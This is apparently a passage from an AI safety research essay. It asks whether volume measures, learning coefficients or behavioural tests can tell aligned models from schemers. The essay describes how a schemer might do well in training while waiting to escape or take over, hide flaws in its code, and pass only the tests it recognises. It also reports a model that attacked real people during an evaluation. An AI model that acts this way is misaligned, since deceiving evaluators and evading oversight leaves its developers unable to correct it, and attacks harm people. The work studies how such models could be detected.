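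The seed frequency is only a starting point for someone who already has the finished model, because interventions on that model can provide direct evidence of the mechanism it uses. For example, He and colleagues confirmed most of their claims about individual models without knowing anything about other seeds. The frequency matters more before training, or when nobody knows how to test for the mechanism. All copies of a deployed model have the same weights, so if 1% of training runs produce a harmful mechanism, there is a 1% chance that every copy has it and a 99% chance that none does.

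## Applying the measures to aligned and scheming models

Suppose an aligned model and a schemer share a world model and give the same outputs on every training input. Whether a measure of simplicity can distinguish them depends partly on whether they also give the same outputs on all other inputs. In the table, "yes" means that the measure can give two such models different values, but doesn't necessarily do so.

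| Measure | Separates training-equivalent models? | Separates function-equivalent models? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function prior on a finite list of inputs | Only if they differ on an input in the list | No | The list, a distribution over weights, and enough random draws to see both sets of outputs |
| All-inputs volume | Yes | No | Outputs on every possible input |
| Local volume | Yes, even on inputs where they agree | Yes, including some that most people would say share a mechanism | The trained weights, a distribution over weights, a dataset and a tolerance |
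| Learning coefficient | In some architectures | In some architectures | Weights at a minimum of the loss, a data distribution and many sampling steps |
| Seed frequency | Yes, with a test that tells them apart | Yes, if the test examines their internals | Many training runs and a rule for sorting the results |

The all-inputs volume is the quantity in Bushnaq's bound. It includes every weight setting that matches a model's outputs, wherever the setting lies in weight space, so it depends only on the model's function.

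All five measures are hard to apply to this pair in practice. To separate the models with a function prior, someone would have to know of an input that signals an unguarded moment and add it to the list of inputs. Even then, random weights would almost never reproduce a language model's outputs. The all-inputs volume covers every unguarded moment, but nobody can run a model on every possible text.

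Local volume and the learning coefficient might differ between the two models even on training data, but a developer with one finished model gets only one value of each and can't tell from those values which kind of model it is. Counting seeds requires a test that identifies schemers, and a developer who had such a test could use it on the finished model.

Local measures can also leave out part of the argument for scheming. Suppose a network stores its goal in 50 weights and has to store every possible goal equally precisely. The neighbourhoods of the aligned model and of any particular schemer could then be the same size. If more goals lead to scheming, schemers as a class would still take up more weight space, but neither the local volume nor the learning coefficient around one schemer would show this.

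### How much a goal adds to a model

Carlsmith made rough estimates of how much complexity a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a language model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. On average, each concept then takes up at most a million parameters. A schemer that used one parameter for its goal and did not represent honesty at all would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

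But both models need the concept of honesty, as in the objection to Hubinger's talk, so the relevant measure is how many extra parameters it takes to turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complicated idea, but for someone who already understands both, pursuing it does not obviously take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

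To estimate the extra parameters needed, he imagines that the model stores its concepts in a numbered database and that its goal is a pointer to one entry. If the database had $2^{50}$ entries (about $10^{15}$), a 50-bit label could identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the intended goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest goal that leads to scheming. That is one 20-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

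The difference could be even smaller. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the intended goal is entry 12,634, and some of the first 100 entries would motivate scheming. If low-numbered entries have shorter labels, pointing to entry 100 takes about 7 fewer bits than pointing to the intended goal. If the prior probability halves with each additional bit, the schemer's prior probability is about 126 times the aligned model's.

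Adding up the probabilities of all the schemers does not raise the maximum in this picture. If every label has 50 bits, the intended goal has a prior probability of $2^{-50}$, and the goals that lead to scheming have a combined probability of at most 1. The odds in favour of scheming are therefore at most $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, to 1.

However, this limit depends on the network encoding its goal efficiently, and setting a parameter can take more than one bit. In the earlier example of an unused branch, setting one weight to within 0.1 of a target value took 3.0 nats. Setting 50 weights that precisely would take about 152 nats, which corresponds to odds of $10^{66}$ to 1. Carlsmith himself doubts that one should rely much on pointers and databases. His 50 parameters illustrate how small the difference might be, but nobody has measured it in a real model.

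### Fifty bits in a billion

If training sampled models exactly in proportion to their volume, a 50-bit advantage for scheming models would mean that, all else equal, training would produce an aligned model about once in $10^{15}$ runs.

Current methods could not detect a difference of 50 bits. The estimated local volume of Pythia 31M, $1/10^{3.6\times10^8}$, corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Fifty bits, or 15 powers of ten, is about one part in 24 million of that. The total for a trillion-parameter model would presumably be far larger, while the difference between the goals might still be only 50 bits.

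The next table shows how large an error in measuring the neighbourhood's radius would be enough to hide a difference of a given size in a network with 31 million weights. It also gives the difference in the learning coefficient λ that would have the same effect on a Bayesian learner's odds after a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

| Difference in volume | Odds if training samples exactly by volume | Error in every radius that would hide it | Equivalent difference in λ |
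|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 2 parts in 100 million | 0.05 |
| 10 bits | 1,000 to 1 | 2 parts in 10 million | 0.5 |
| 50 bits | $10^{15}$ to 1 | 1 part in a million | 2.5 |

The actual errors are much larger, since Scherlis and Belrose's estimates can be too small by millions of powers of ten. Rounding can also distort the estimates. When they set the tolerance to a millionth of a nat, the measured volume of their poisoned network collapsed because the computer's arithmetic was not precise enough to find the radius.

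If an aligned model and a schemer had almost identical weights, estimating the ratio of the two volumes directly, using the same random directions for both, might cancel most of these errors. But two separately trained models could store the same world model in completely different weights, so their errors needn't match.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a slower method, thermodynamic integration, which computes a volume by sampling nearby weights at a series of noise levels. They expect it could be more accurate, though they have not tried it. Researchers could also measure only the weights that store the goal, so that the world model contributes no error. They already estimate learning coefficients for selected parts of a network, such as individual attention heads, but to do the same for a goal they would first have to find the weights that store it.

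Training is also probably not sensitive to a difference this small. In Scherlis and Belrose's equation for the odds between two regions, a density ratio of $10^{15}$ favoring the smaller region would cancel a 50-bit advantage in volume. Their restricted volume hypothesis is most plausible when volumes differ enormously, so it gives little reason to expect volume to decide the outcome here.

### A wider choice of goals against extra reasoning

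Even if schemers can have simpler goals, they have to do reasoning that aligned models don't. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It also has to check whether it's time to escape or take over. Finally, if it undermines its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, it has to avoid getting caught.

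A capable model might easily work out that it should do well in training. Checking for opportunities to misbehave seems harder, since developers may set up fake ones as traps. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where police keep trying to trick people into crime. Undermining its developers would be harder still, just as sabotaging the Manhattan Project would have been harder for a spy than pretending to be loyal. But a schemer can skip both and behave like any other model until it sees a clear opportunity.

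He then supposes that a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that a schemer's decision to do well in training takes ten of them. That uses 0.1% of the computation that could otherwise go towards earning reward. By his estimate of a million parameters per concept, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

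This comparison is between computation and parameters, but the volume measures don't count computation. Ten steps of scheming count against the schemer only if they worsen its performance in training or require extra weights.

Even a tiny effect on performance could be decisive for an ideal Bayesian learner. With a trillion training tokens, an advantage of $3.5\times10^{-11}$ nats per token is enough to offset 50 bits. Real training is probably much less sensitive. Carlsmith thinks differences of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters could easily matter less than how early developers stop training or how much space they give the model to write out its reasoning.

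If the two models are exactly training-equivalent, performance can't distinguish them, so only the extra weights matter. By the earlier branch calculation, 100 weights used only for scheming and active a thousand times in training would add about 500 bits, ten times what the simpler goal could save in Carlsmith's database. But a model that already uses the same reasoning for ordinary tasks might need almost no extra weights.

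A schemer could also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out for every input. Carlsmith points out that this might make the schemer unstable. Once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training could keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

Carlsmith mentions one more possible disadvantage for schemers, by analogy with two people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, while the other wants the money so that he can make paperclips. Carlsmith expects the first to be the better brick-stacker, since someone who loves the work is likely to have many useful tastes and habits related to bricks. But he considers the argument fairly speculative and puts little weight on it. He also notes that humans' competing goals, such as sleep and pleasure, complicate the comparison.

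The wider choice of goals gives schemers an advantage of unknown size, at most 50 bits if the database picture is roughly right. Their extra reasoning might need no additional bits, or it might need ten times that maximum. Which effect is larger depends on how many weights a real schemer would use only for scheming, and there is no good estimate of that number.

### Models trained to have hidden goals

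Researchers could test these ideas by training pairs of models that behave identically in training, giving one model in each pair a hidden goal, and comparing their volumes or learning coefficients. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for the learning coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose say only that they hope their method will eventually help detect scheming.

The closest attempt to compare aligned and scheming models by volume is EleutherAI's follow-up with the POSER benchmark, whose misaligned models had been trained to misbehave when they were unlikely to get caught. Sensitivity to small weight changes distinguished them poorly from the aligned models. Research on models with hidden triggers generally uses other methods. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares models' activations.

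Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result for the learning coefficient in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is the difference between an agent's expected reward and the best possible reward. They then trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training levels and could be anywhere in the rest.

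The agents typically went through three stages. At first they moved up or left at random. Then they headed for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally they went straight to the cheese. These are the average estimates of λ from 25 seeds.

| Stage | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner | 126 | 47 |
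| Goes to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Here the intended goal is more complex by this measure than the unintended one. But going to the cheese earns more reward, so the two policies are not training-equivalent. For example, if going to the cheese earned 0.1 more reward per level, a Bayesian learner would switch to it after about 20,000 levels, ignoring constant factors.

The two policies would earn the same reward if the cheese were always in the corner, and earlier researchers found that agents trained this way learn to go to the corner. But the estimates of 126 and 329 don't apply to that case. Without levels where the cheese is elsewhere, changing the weights that make an agent follow the cheese would no longer affect the regret, so λ for the cheese-seeking agent would probably fall.

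The corner-seeking agent is also not a schemer, since it doesn't pursue the cheese as a means to reach the corner. A schemer on this grid would have to go to the cheese throughout training, as an aligned agent does, and also contain whatever gave it a different goal. The schemer's λ might therefore be higher than the cheese-seeking agent's.

In every run, the estimate of λ gradually fell during the third stage, although the agent's policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. So the learning coefficient may be able to distinguish networks that behave nearly the same. But the estimates had standard deviations of 47 and 85 across seeds, far larger than the difference of 2.5 that would correspond to 50 bits. Part of that variation presumably reflects real differences between runs, but it would still be very hard to attribute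 a difference of 2.5 to the agents' goals.

### Models that recognise tests

If these measures can't identify a schemer, developers might try to infer a model's mechanism from its behaviour in tests. This works only if the tests include inputs on which a schemer would behave differently from an aligned model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described why such tests are becoming less informative. In one pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

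A model that considers this possibility may still misjudge whether it is being tested, and models don't always reveal what they recognise. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's testing but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Suppose an aligned model passes every test, while a schemer passes every test it recognises but fails half of the rest. The table gives the odds in favour of the aligned model after 100 independent passes, if the two were equally probable beforehand.

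| Share of tests the schemer recognises | Chance that it passes a test | Odds in favour of the aligned model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | $10^{30}$ to 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 38,000 to 1 |
| 96% | 98% | 7.5 to 1 |

The same 100 passes can thus be overwhelming or fairly weak evidence, and they would be no evidence if the schemer recognised every test.

However, AISI's finding does not show that the model is a schemer. An aligned model that understands its situation would also notice when a scenario looks artificial. If both kinds of model would consider this possibility in 96% of cases, observing it does not change the odds that the model is a schemer. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude encourage it to mention when it thinks it is in a test, as long as it behaves as if the consequences may be real.

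In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) stresses that whether a model behaves differently because it suspects a test is a separate question. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But Anthropic published little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Even if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it may not be doing so to protect a hidden goal.

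In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning indicates that it thinks it is in a simulation. They studied an incident in which an earlier model tried to attack real people during a security evaluation. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.
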